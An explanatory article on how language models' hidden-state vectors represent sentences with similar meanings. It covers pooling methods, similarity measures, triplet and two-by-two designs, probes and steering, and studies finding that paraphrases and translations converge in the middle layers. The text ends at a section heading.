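# How language models represent sentences with similar meanings, and what small changes of meaning do to those representations

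## What is a sentence's representation, and how are two of them compared?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The network turns each word or word piece in a sentence into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and every layer changes those vectors. Together, the vectors make up the model's representation of the sentence.

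One meaning can be worded in many ways, and a small change of wording can reverse it. "The attorney rescued the writer" means nearly the same as "The lawyer saved the author", although the two share only the word "the". "The author saved the lawyer" uses the same words as the second sentence but describes a different event. To find out whether a model's vectors reflect meaning or wording, researchers run sentences through the model and compare the resulting vectors. They mostly use open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, because anyone can download these and inspect all their internal values. Whether vectors reflect meaning matters to anyone trying to read or alter it inside a model, because a topic detector or a vector that steers the model's answers is useful only if sentences with the same meaning produce similar vectors, however they are phrased.

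### One sentence on its way through the network

A language model's tokeniser first cuts a sentence such as "The lawyer saved the author." into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, so this sentence has six tokens, one for each of the five words and one for the full stop. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, two of the models in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* by Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025). At this stage, the vector for "author" depends only on the word itself and, in some models, its position in the sentence.

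The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small and 32 in Llama 2. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes a new vector and adds it to what was already there. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations. In simplified notation, with h(i, l) for the vector at token position i after layer l, they are:

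mid(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + Attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = mid(i, l) + FeedForward(mid(i, l))

Each block adds its output to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) made "residual stream" the standard name for this running vector. Its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. Information a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it by adding its negative.

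Attention is the only step at which information moves from one position to another. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1. It then transforms the vectors at those positions and adds their weighted sum to the stream at the current position. At "author", some head might put most of its weight on "saved" and so bring information about the verb into the vector for the noun. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

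Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which attention runs only from left to right. The hidden state at each token therefore depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at "lawyer" is the same in "The lawyer saved the author" and "The lawyer was saved by the author". The lawyer is the agent (the one who acts) in the first sentence and the patient (the one acted on) in the second. Linguists call these thematic roles, and only the hidden states at later positions can encode which one the lawyer has.

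After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by another matrix to get a score for every vocabulary entry, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training rewards only this prediction, so the hidden state at the full stop has to help predict how the next sentence begins. It contains a summary of the sentence only to the extent that a summary helps with that prediction.

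### Making one vector out of many

After each layer, the model represents the lawyer sentence as six vectors and its passive counterpart, "The author was saved by the lawyer.", as eight. The architecture doesn't provide a separate vector for the whole sentence. To compare the two sentences, we first need to build a sentence vector for each, which is a single vector made from the hidden states of one layer. There are three common ways to do this.

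One simple way to represent a sentence is to take the hidden state of its last token. With left-to-right attention, only the final position can draw on every word, so Denning and colleagues use the hidden state at the full stop in their left-to-right models. But everything then has to fit through one position. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) describes this as an information bottleneck and reports that last-token vectors get sharply worse as the input grows longer. This is probably a minor problem for a five-word sentence. Last-token vectors are also nearly identical across sentences in the early layers, because the full stop starts with the same embedding in every sentence. They grow apart only as attention brings in the words.

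The average over all tokens, also known as mean pooling, keeps something from every position and has the same size for any sentence length, but it ignores word order. At the embedding stage, "The lawyer saved the author." and "The author saved the lawyer." have exactly the same average because they contain the same tokens. Their averages differ in later layers only because attention has changed each word's vector according to its context. With left-to-right attention, a word can influence only its own vector and those after it, so a plain average favours the beginning of the sentence, as *MEXA* (2024) points out. *MEXA* considers a weighted average that gives later tokens more weight because they have taken in more context.

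Joining the hidden states end to end preserves position as well as content. For six tokens in Llama 2 it yields a vector of 24,576 numbers, and *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) notes that the amount of computation restricts the method to texts of moderate length. The method also requires the same number of tokens from every sentence, so Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, join only the last few tokens, six for one of their datasets and three for another. The last three tokens of the lawyer sentence are "the", "author" and the full stop, so their hidden states contain only the information about the lawyer that attention has carried forward. Joining also means that hidden states are compared position by position, which matches "author" in the active sentence with "lawyer" in the passive one.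 This is useful for studying grammatical structure, but in a study of meaning it lowers the measured similarity of paraphrases that change the word order.

There is no single correct choice among the three. A similarity that holds for averages may not hold for last tokens, so it is reassuring when a study tries more than one. Denning and colleagues repeated their analysis with averages and got qualitatively the same results.

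### Angle, distance and what all vectors share

Two measures do most of the work of comparing sentence vectors. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

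Unlike cosine, distance depends on how long the vectors are. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and found that last-token vectors become longer from layer to layer, and that the distances between them grow in a similar pattern. A raw distance in layer 5 is therefore not comparable with one in layer 25. Scaling every vector to length 1 first, as Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, removes the effect of length. The squared distance is then 2 − 2cos(u, v), so both measures rank any set of pairs by similarity in the same order.

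Cosine can also mislead when vectors share a large component. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a dot product of 100, and each has length √101, so their cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. It is this high only because both vectors contain the 10. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0.5, 0.5), leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions.

The example exaggerates a little, because subtracting the mean of any two different vectors from each of them always makes them opposite. In practice, the mean has to come from a large sample of other text. If that mean were (10, 0, 0), the pair would become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0 and so are unrelated rather than opposite. The original cosine of 0.99 came only from what every vector in the space has in common.

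Real models have such a common component, and it can be very large. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reported an average of about 0.6 for GPT-2 in layers 2 to 8, and close to 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of it to a few "rogue" dimensions whose values lie far from zero. In the final layer of XLNet, one dimension out of 768 had an average value of 180, while the rest averaged about −0.08. In two of XLNet's layers, a single dimension supplied 99% or more of the average cosine between random tokens. But when they set individual dimensions to zero, the ones that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly dominant effect on the model's predictions. A raw cosine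 can therefore mostly reflect dimensions that matter little to what the model does.

The usual remedy is to subtract the mean, and often also to divide each dimension by its standard deviation, before computing cosines. Denning and colleagues do both, using averages from a large corpus of American English. In *Ablating Archetypes*, a 2026 paper on sparse autoencoders (a tool explained below), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres in layer 6 of the small model Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) apply this correction to every similarity figure they report in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*.

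The effect of centring still depends on which vectors the mean is taken over. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared a model's vectors for demographic groups with those groups' real survey answers. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each type of group that Robbani measured. The apparent gain came from differences in scale between the types.

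Every similarity score needs to be compared with a baseline of scores for unrelated sentences, using the same model, layer and kind of sentence vector. Schulte and Rügamer found that the average cosine between different passages was around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and around 0.8 in Pythia. A cosine of 0.8 between the lawyer sentence and its paraphrase would therefore be strong evidence that they are related in Llama, but no evidence in Pythia. The unrelated sentences should ideally resemble the test sentences in length and form, because "The pilot thanked the baker." may be close to the lawyer sentence only because both are short active sentences with a full stop. Acevedo and colleagues use a measure that ranks neighbours instead of measuring angles, and they check that randomly paired sentences score 0 on it at every layer.

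### Separating meaning from wording

A baseline can show that two sentences' vectors are more similar than expected by chance, but not why. Paraphrases often share words, and shared words alone can make vectors similar. Experiments therefore need sentence pairs that are similar in wording or in meaning, but not both.

The simplest such design is a triplet. It consists of an original, a paraphrase and a distractor, which is a sentence that shares most of its words with the original but means something else. For the lawyer sentence these could be:

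- original: "The lawyer saved the author."
- paraphrase: "The attorney rescued the writer."
- distractor: "The author saved the lawyer."

Rizwan and colleagues count a triplet as a success when the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The success rate at each layer gives a curve across the model's depth. If the three distances were in random order, a third of the triplets would succeed. A representation that recorded only which words occur would do far worse, because it would fail on every triplet like this one, where the distractor has the same words as the original. A rate well below one third therefore means that wording outweighs meaning in the representation.

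A distractor can also be a minimal edit, which changes one or a few words without swapping roles. For example, "The lawyer saved the author" can become "The lawyer sued the author" or "The lawyer did not save the author." Distractors vary in how hard they are to tell from the original, so a success rate always depends on the kind used.

The triplet leaves grammatical structure uncontrolled, and a two-by-two table brings it in. Denning and colleagues wrote 94 active sentences, "The lawyer saved the author" among them, and made four versions of each:

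| | Same structure (active) | Different structure (passive) |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Different meaning | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

They then measured how similar each version is to the original. The key comparison is between "The author was saved by the lawyer" and "The author saved the lawyer". Both keep the original nouns and verb and put the author first and the lawyer last. They differ only in "was" and "by", which determine who saved whom. If thematic roles weigh more than structure, the passive sentence should be closer to the original; if structure weighs more, the role-swapped active sentence should be closer. In the four models tested, similarity followed structure. The two sentences are not perfectly matched, since the passive adds two words to the original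 and the role-swapped sentence adds none. The synonym versions in the other two cells serve as controls.

Either person could plausibly save the other, so knowledge about lawyers and authors doesn't help identify who saved whom. "The boy kicked the ball" would be unsuitable because balls don't kick. Denning and colleagues also had 120 people, 117 of whom gave usable responses, rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100. These ratings are needed to check whether people also group sentences by structure before faulting a model for doing so.

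### Reading a representation and changing it

Similarity scores compare whole vectors, but a difference in meaning may affect only a small part of a vector. Researchers have several tools for finding or changing such parts.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property of a sentence from hidden states, such as whether its tone is positive or negative. They then test it on sentences it was not trained on. A linear probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts the property.

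Researchers don't need to name a property in advance to use a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few features, chosen from a set with more features than the hidden state has dimensions. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and try to work out what it represents.

Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another. Suppose the model reads "The lawyer saved the author. The person who was saved is the" and continues with "author". A researcher can insert a hidden state from a run on the same text with "lawyer" and "author" swapped, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes to "lawyer". If it does, the inserted state had a causal effect on the answer.

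A steering vector is a vector added to a model's hidden states while it runs, to push its output towards some concept or behaviour. It is often computed by subtracting the average hidden state of one set of texts from that of another. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, explains why the architecture does not guarantee that adding such a vector will have a predictable result. Although layers add their outputs to the residual stream, every later layer computes its output non-linearly from the altered state. Steering often works, but only experiments can establish when it does.

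Probes and sparse autoencoders read a representation, while patching and steering change it. Successfully reading information from a representation does not imply that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between hidden states and a property. Because the stream is additive, what one layer adds remains available to a probe at a later layer, even if no later layer uses it. The probe may also have learned to work out the property from other information in the vector, which is why careful studies compare it with a probe trained on scrambled labels.

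Robbani's study of Mistral-7B found a wide gap between what a probe can recover from the model and what affects the model's answers. A linear probe on 128 numbers from a single attention head came 21–31% closer to the real survey answers of demographic groups than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the entire identity in the prompt shifted the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. The probe also recovered almost nothing about how the groups rank on any single question. The study covers one domain and mainly one model, so the size of the gap may well be different for something as basic as who saved whom. Researchers could not have found the gap with a probe alone; they also had to change the input and examine the output.

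## Do paraphrases come together inside the network?

Paraphrases largely come together inside the network, mostly in the middle layers. The most detailed evidence comes from Acevedo and colleagues, who worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. They measured how similar the vectors of paraphrases are at each layer, then removed part of the meaning or part of the grammar from those vectors to see which the similarity depends on.

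### Pairs that share only meaning or only grammar

The starting material was 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words, which the chatbot Gemini wrote to fit 96 grammatical patterns. A pattern here is a sequence of parts of speech. "We must carefully observe the rules" follows the pattern pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun. Chatbots then wrote several partners for each sentence:

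- a syntax twin, which has the same pattern but an unrelated meaning ("We can barely see the stars")
- an English paraphrase with a different grammatical structure ("The rules must be followed with care")
- translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish ("Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas")

The originals and their syntax twins share only about a tenth of their words. Paraphrases tend to share more, so the researchers discarded any pair with a lexical overlap of 0.65 or above, which left about 2,000 pairs. They made sentence vectors from the hidden states of the last three tokens for paraphrases and the last six for syntax twins, and tried both joining and averaging them.

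### Comparing neighbourhoods

The similarity score compares the neighbourhoods of original sentences with those of their paraphrases. For example, among the originals, the nearest neighbour of "We must carefully observe the rules" might be a sentence about obeying a referee. The score then depends on where the paraphrase of the referee sentence ranks when all the other paraphrases are ordered by their distance from the first sentence's paraphrase, "The rules must be followed with care". The two neighbourhoods match if it ranks first and hardly match if it ranks 900th.

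Averaging this rank over all sentences gives R(originals → paraphrases). The same procedure in the other direction gives R(paraphrases → originals). With N pairs, the score is

similarity = 1 − [R(originals → paraphrases) + R(paraphrases → originals)] / N

With 2,000 pairs and a mean rank of 100 in both directions, the score is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.90. If every nearest neighbour kept its first place, the score would be 0.999. If the two sets were unrelated, the mean rank would be about 1,000 and the score would be about 0. A score of 0.90 is a weaker match than it may seem, because a sentence's nearest neighbour in one set ranks, on average, only around the top 5% in the other.

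Adding the same vector to every sentence's representation leaves the distances between them unchanged, so the large component that all hidden states share doesn't inflate this score the way it inflates a cosine. (This is only approximately true here, because Acevedo and colleagues first scale the vectors to length 1.) But for the same reason, the score ignores how far a sentence is from its own paraphrase. If a model added a fixed "passive voice" vector to every paraphrase, the paraphrases could all lie far from the originals and still score 0.999. A high score means that the model arranges the paraphrases relative to one another much as it arranges the originals. Checking whether each sentence also lies near its own paraphrase requires a retrieval test, which the study includes.

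### Low at the start, high in the middle

In the early layers of DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between the representations of paraphrases is low. It rises with depth, is high in the central layers, and stays high until a clear drop at the last layer. The similarity between translations of the same sentences follows nearly the same curve.

Scores for grammatical similarity vary much less across layers. With joined hidden states, syntax twins score above 0.7 at every layer, which means a mean rank below about 315 out of 2,098. They score lower with averaged hidden states, which keep less of the word order, but still above 0.4 at every layer. Averaging raises the score for paraphrases.

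Acevedo and colleagues found broadly the same curves in two much smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b. In Gemma, though, the similarity of paraphrases peaks much earlier and then falls to its lowest point in the network, which doesn't happen in the other two. "The middle layers" is therefore a rough description, and anyone who wants the best layer of a particular model has to find it by measuring the similarity at each layer.

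The researchers think the similarity is low at first because early layers still reflect the words and structures of the input, which differ between paraphrases. They think later layers combine these words and structures into a meaning.

Part of the rise probably has a simpler cause, though. The sentence vectors for paraphrases cover only the last three tokens, roughly "observe the rules" and "followed with care". In the first few layers, attention has moved little information from the rest of the sentence to those positions, so the vectors can't yet represent the whole meaning.

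A study that averages over all tokens doesn't have this problem. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, half of them encoders such as BERT, which process text in both directions. To measure how closely two models match in which sentences they represent as similar, they computed the distances between all pairs of 750 sentences in each model and correlated the two sets of distances. When both models received the original sentences, the correlation near the end of the network was 0.47. They then gave the second model altered sentences and measured the distances between these and the originals in that model. The correlation was 0.44 with paraphrases and 0.22 with the original words in random order.

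In the first layer, scrambled sentences did almost as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases, but paraphrases overtook the scrambled sentences within the early layers. The change from words towards meaning is therefore not just a by-product of looking at the last three tokens, although Wu and Khosla measured agreement between models, not similarity within a single model.

A similar pattern appears in program code. *TokDrift* (2025) compares a model's hidden states before and after rewriting code in ways that don't change what it does. The similarity is high in the middle layers and drops at the last one. But a few spacing changes produce low similarity even in the middle layers, so a trivial difference in form can substantially change how a model represents code.

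Paraphrases also don't converge to a single point. Wu and Khosla took 150 sentences with 50 rewordings each and tested whether rewordings of the same sentence that are close together in one model are also close together in others. The average correlation between models was 0.50, about the same as the 0.48 for sentences with different meanings. Random noise alone would not produce this correlation, so even near the end of the network, the vectors contain consistent information about how a sentence is worded.

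### Averaging out the wording

If paraphrases share part of their vectors, it should be possible to isolate that part. Acevedo and colleagues did this by averaging. Their semantic centroid for a sentence is the average vector of its six translations. The translations differ in words and grammar, so averaging should partly cancel those differences and keep what the translations share. The syntactic centroid is the average vector of sentences with the same grammatical pattern but unrelated meanings. Neither average includes the original sentence, and the semantic one also leaves out its English paraphrase.

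To remove a centroid c from a sentence vector x, they subtract the part of x that lies along c, which is called its projection:

x′ = x − [(x · c) / (c · c)] c

If x = (3, 4) and the centroid c = (1, 0), the projection of x on c is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 4). The squared length falls from 25 to 16, a drop of 36%. A longer centroid such as (10, 0) would give the same result, because only its direction matters.

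Subtracting the whole centroid would be a mistake, because it could add the same large component to two unrelated vectors and make them look almost identical. Acevedo and colleagues saw this happen in the early layers when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from both an English sentence and its paraphrase.

### Removing meaning and removing grammar

Removing the semantic centroid from both sentences in each paraphrase pair greatly reduces their similarity, especially in the middle layers. As a control, the researchers removed the centroid of another, randomly chosen sentence, and the similarity fell less. Including more than four languages in the centroid makes little difference.

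Removing the syntactic centroid also lowers the similarity of syntax twins, but the control, which removes the centroid of a wrong pattern, gives less clear results. With averaged hidden states, the control lowers similarity less at every layer. With joined hidden states, it lowers similarity less near the beginning and end of the network but has a strong effect in the middle, which the researchers don't explain.

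They then tested whether removing each centroid affects the other kind of similarity. Removing the semantic centroid from syntax twins hardly changes their similarity, and removing a random semantic centroid has about the same small effect. Removing the syntactic centroid from the original sentences clearly lowers their similarity to their paraphrases, and by more than removing a random syntactic centroid does. By this measure, grammar is nearly independent of meaning, but meaning depends partly on grammar.

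Two further tests use individual sentences instead of neighbourhoods. In the first, a linear probe predicts which of the 96 grammatical patterns a sentence follows. The second, the retrieval test, compares a sentence with all the paraphrases by cosine similarity and counts a success if its own paraphrase is among the closest three. Random guessing would succeed about 1% of the time on the first test, if the patterns were equally common, and less than 0.2% of the time on the second. The table gives the best result from any layer.

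| Removed from the sentence | DeepSeek-V3: grammar | DeepSeek-V3: paraphrase | Qwen2-7b: grammar | Qwen2-7b: paraphrase | Gemma3-12b: grammar | Gemma3-12b: paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Its syntactic centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| A random semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
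| A random syntactic centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The neighbourhood score leaves open whether paraphrases lie near each other. The retrieval test shows that they do, at least once the researchers have subtracted the average vector from each set. In DeepSeek-V3, 85% of sentences have their own paraphrase among the three closest out of some 2,000. Removing the semantic centroid lowers the figure to 66%. That is still two thirds of the sentences, so much of what identifies a sentence's meaning lies outside this one direction. The table reports the best layer in each case, so the drop may be larger in some of the central layers.

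Removing the syntactic centroid may leave some grammatical information behind, even though it cut the probe's grammar accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10. The researchers had trained the probe on intact syntax twins, so the fall shows that this probe relied on the centroid's direction. A new probe, trained on sentences after the same removal, might still find other traces of the grammar.

### Why removing grammar both hurts and helps

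Removing the syntactic centroid lowers the neighbourhood score for paraphrases but raises retrieval from 0.85 to 0.90 on nearly the same material. The retrieval gain is larger in Gemma and negligible in Qwen, and its exact size is uncertain because all these figures come from single runs.

Retrieval improves because the paraphrases have different grammar from the originals by design. The grammatical part of a sentence's vector therefore makes it more similar to the wrong paraphrases. Suppose a vector's first coordinate represents grammar and its second represents meaning. The original is (3, 4), its paraphrase is (−3, 4), and an unrelated paraphrase with similar grammar is (4, 3). The original has a cosine of 0.28 with its own paraphrase and 0.96 with the unrelated one, so retrieval fails. Removing the grammatical coordinate turns the original into (0, 4). The cosines become 0.8 and 0.6,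 so retrieval now returns the correct paraphrase.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the neighbourhood score falls because removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as where each noun stands relative to the verb. That may be right, but if it were the whole explanation, we would expect retrieval to get worse too. Grammar may also contribute to the neighbourhood score directly. If the chatbot tended to turn active sentences into passive ones, for instance, two originals with the same grammar would often have paraphrases that also share a grammar. Such pairs would be neighbours in both sets partly because of their grammar, so removing grammar from the originals would make the neighbourhoods agree less, even with the meaning intact. Repeating the test on paraphrases whose grammar is unrelated to that of the originals would help decide between these explanations.

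Either way, the finding that meaning depends on grammar more than grammar depends on meaning rests on the neighbourhood score. In the retrieval test, removing grammar does not harm meaning.

### How much the centroids leave out

In the central layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence vector. That is a lot for two directions, since a random direction in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture well under 0.1% on average. The syntactic centroid accounts for more than the semantic one in the first layers, but for less in the central layers. The rest, which is most of the vector, may contain aspects of grammar and meaning that a simple average misses, along with information unrelated to either.

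In versions of Pythia-6.9b saved during training, the syntactic centroids account for up to about half of the squared length very early on, and the semantic share builds up gradually later.

The test sentences limit what we can conclude about meaning because they have at most ten words, were written by chatbots, and deal with unrelated subjects. A vector needs to represent little more than the topic of following rules to pick out "The rules must be followed with care" from 2,000 paraphrases, and one that confused "must" with "need not" might do just as well. Experiments with distractors are much harder, and they reveal a weakness at about the depth where paraphrase similarity is highest here.

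Acevedo and colleagues also didn't intervene while a model was generating text. They expect that their centroids could steer a model towards or away from a meaning or a sentence structure, but leave testing this to future work. So far, the centroids describe how the vectors lie relative to each other, and it is unknown how much the model's output depends on them.

### Why the middle layers?

Earlier work had found a change in the middle of the network. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied the intrinsic dimension of hidden states, which is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe them locally. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two coordinates specify any position on the sheet, so its intrinsic dimension is 2.

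The estimate comes from distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r is proportional to r^d, so including twice as many neighbours multiplies the distance by 2^(1/d). This factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a flat sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. Measuring how fast the distances grow therefore gives an estimate of d.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to the last-token vectors of 20-token passages in five models with 32 layers each, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Although each vector has 4,096 numbers, the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In most of the models, it began to rise around layer 6 or 7, peaked, and had fallen again by layer 20. In OPT-6.7B the peak came later, from about layer 17 to layer 23. Text with shuffled words produced no such peak, and neither did untrained models.

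Probe accuracy changed at the same depth. In the layers leading into the peak, probes became worse at recovering the length of a passage and the particular words in it, but better at detecting ungrammatical word order, words that don't fit and events in an implausible sequence. Accuracy on these detection tasks levelled off within the peak, and most of the improvement lasted through the later layers. Information about particular words tended to return after the peak, probably because the model eventually has to produce a particular word.

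These results fit the curve for paraphrases well. Cheng and colleagues also used neighbour ranks, on which Acevedo and colleagues' similarity score is based, and found that passages close together at the peak were often far apart at the input. However, the evidence is correlational. The peak, the loss of surface information and the gain in abstract information occur at about the same depth, but Cheng and colleagues did not change the dimension to test whether the surface and abstract information would change too.

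In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 standard tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains between 2% and 16%. Many of these tasks reward similar vectors for texts with similar content, so the results indirectly support the idea that the middle layers represent meaning more cleanly.

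Skean and colleagues describe the middle layers as compressed, which is compatible with a peak in dimension because the two studies measure different things. Cheng and colleagues take one vector from each of thousands of passages and measure how many coordinates are needed to tell the passages apart. Skean and colleagues take all the token vectors within a single passage and measure how evenly they spread over different directions. They express this as an entropy, −Σ p log p, where each p is the share of the total squared length in one direction. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one direction has 99% and another has 1%, it is 0.06. In left-to-right models such as Pythia, this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers, while in BERT the curve is much flatter. The tokens of each passage can lie mostly along one direction while the passages differ from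 each other in many ways.

Much of the drop has little to do with meaning. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced it to the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. In the middle layers, this token's vector can become at least a thousand times longer than the others. If one token has length 1,000 and 99 others have length 1, the long one's direction accounts for at least 99.99% of the total squared length, and the entropy is close to 0 whatever the other tokens represent. When the researchers stopped the first feed-forward block of Llama-3-8B from adding its output to this token, the long vector never formed and the entropy stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

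Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think that compression helps the middle layers represent the content of a text, because simple classifiers do best between 25% and 75% of the network's depth, where entropy is low. This overlap is weak evidence that compression causes the better classification. Their results on next-word prediction are more informative about paraphrases. Prediction keeps improving up to the last layer, and in several models it improves most near the end. The final layers therefore seem to rework the vectors to choose the next word, which is a plausible reason why paraphrases move apart again at the output.

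### Averaged paraphrases and the human brain

Averaging over sentences with the same meaning has also been tested without comparing vectors with one another. In *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the brain activity of volunteers reading sentences in an fMRI scanner, which records changes in blood flow as a sign of activity. They had Gemini write 70 paraphrases of each sentence and averaged the vectors of between 5 and 70 of them. They then fitted a linear model to predict activity in the brain's language areas from the average.

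The average of a language model's representations of five paraphrases predicted brain activity less well than the representation of the sentence people actually read. Predictions steadily improved as the researchers added more paraphrases. In some cases they became better than those from the original sentence, mainly with stronger models such as Gemma 3, but more often they remained somewhat worse. If averaging preserved only what the model encodes about meaning, and the brain encoded only meaning, the average should have predicted at least as well as the original. Saha and colleagues infer that activity in the language areas reflects both a sentence's content, which many rewordings share, and something about its exact form.

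However, better predictions of brain activity don't necessarily come from a purer representation of meaning. The researchers also had Gemini write paraphrases with details that the original only implies, such as maple syrup for a sentence about eating a pancake. On the same set of sentences, even a few of these paraphrases predicted brain activity much better than the original did. Ordinary paraphrases may help partly in the same way, by adding related words, as well as by cancelling out differences in wording.

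The layer may matter too. Saha and colleagues took their vectors from the second-to-last layer, but the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that predictions of brain activity often peak in intermediate layers. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that the layers that best predict brain activity also tend to have a high intrinsic dimension. Averages from intermediate layers might therefore do better.

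The benefit was clearest for 627 sentences from short passages on concrete topics, such as professions, birds or musical instruments, and weaker for 1,000 isolated six-word sentences. Saha and colleagues point out that short, abstract sentences are hard to paraphrase in varied ways, and that the six-word dataset contains only the average response of the language areas, which hides local differences. The six-word sentences are also the closest in length to those that Acevedo and colleagues used, so centroids made from longer and more varied sentences might capture more of the meaning than theirs do.

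## Does the same meaning in another language land in the same place?

Translations of the same sentence get similar vectors in the middle layers, at least in languages with plenty of training data. Translation is the cleanest kind of paraphrase because it replaces nearly every word. "The lawyer saved the author" and its Chinese translation, "律师救了作者", have no tokens in common, so if a model gives them similar vectors, shared wording can't be the reason. Results for English and another European language, such as Italian, are weaker evidence because the two sentences may share words. "Hospital" is the same word in English and Spanish, and names and numbers often stay the same in translation.

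### Sentences from novels

*A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* tested DeepSeek-V3 on between 1,000 and 3,000 sentence pairs per language. The pairs came from novels, and each had an English sentence and its Dutch, French, German, Hungarian, Italian or Spanish version. Each sentence had 40 to 80 tokens, many more than the short sentences in the paraphrase experiments. The analysis left out the last two tokens of each sentence, which were nearly always punctuation and would have made unrelated sentences look alike.

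Their measure uses the same neighbour ranks as the similarity score in the previous section, but keeps the two directions apart. With N pairs and a mean rank of R from English to Italian,

imbalance(English → Italian) = 2R / (N − 1)

The imbalance is close to 0 if the neighbourhoods match and about 1 if they are unrelated. It can differ between the two directions when one set of vectors contains more information than the other. For example, if y = x², x contains more information because y doesn't give the sign of x. Points that are close in x are also close in y, but x = 2 and x = −2 are far apart and have the same y.

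For all six languages, the imbalance was lowest in the central layers. With the translations shuffled so that the pairs no longer matched, it was about 1 at every layer. Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters produced similar curves, with better matches in the larger models. DeepSeek-V3's vectors for captions also predicted which photographs were neighbours in DINOv2, a separately trained image model, with an imbalance of only about 0.10.

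The shared content is spread over many tokens. The average of the last 20 tokens gave the best match between English and Italian, and the last token alone gave the worst. At the best layer, the two languages had roughly 10% of their near neighbours in common using the last token, 20% using 20 joined tokens and 40% using their average. Joining probably does worse than averaging because translation changes word order.

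The last token may do so badly partly because the punctuation was removed. The last token is then usually the end of an ordinary word, which may be a different word in each language, and its hidden state also has to help predict the punctuation that would have followed. Averaging reduces noise and collects information from more positions.

English vectors predicted the neighbourhoods of their translations better than the reverse, most clearly in the last quarter of the network. Around the middle, where the match was best, prediction worked equally well in both directions. This suggests that English has no special status in the middle layers, although other methods have suggested that it does.

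### Neutral concepts or an English-leaning space?

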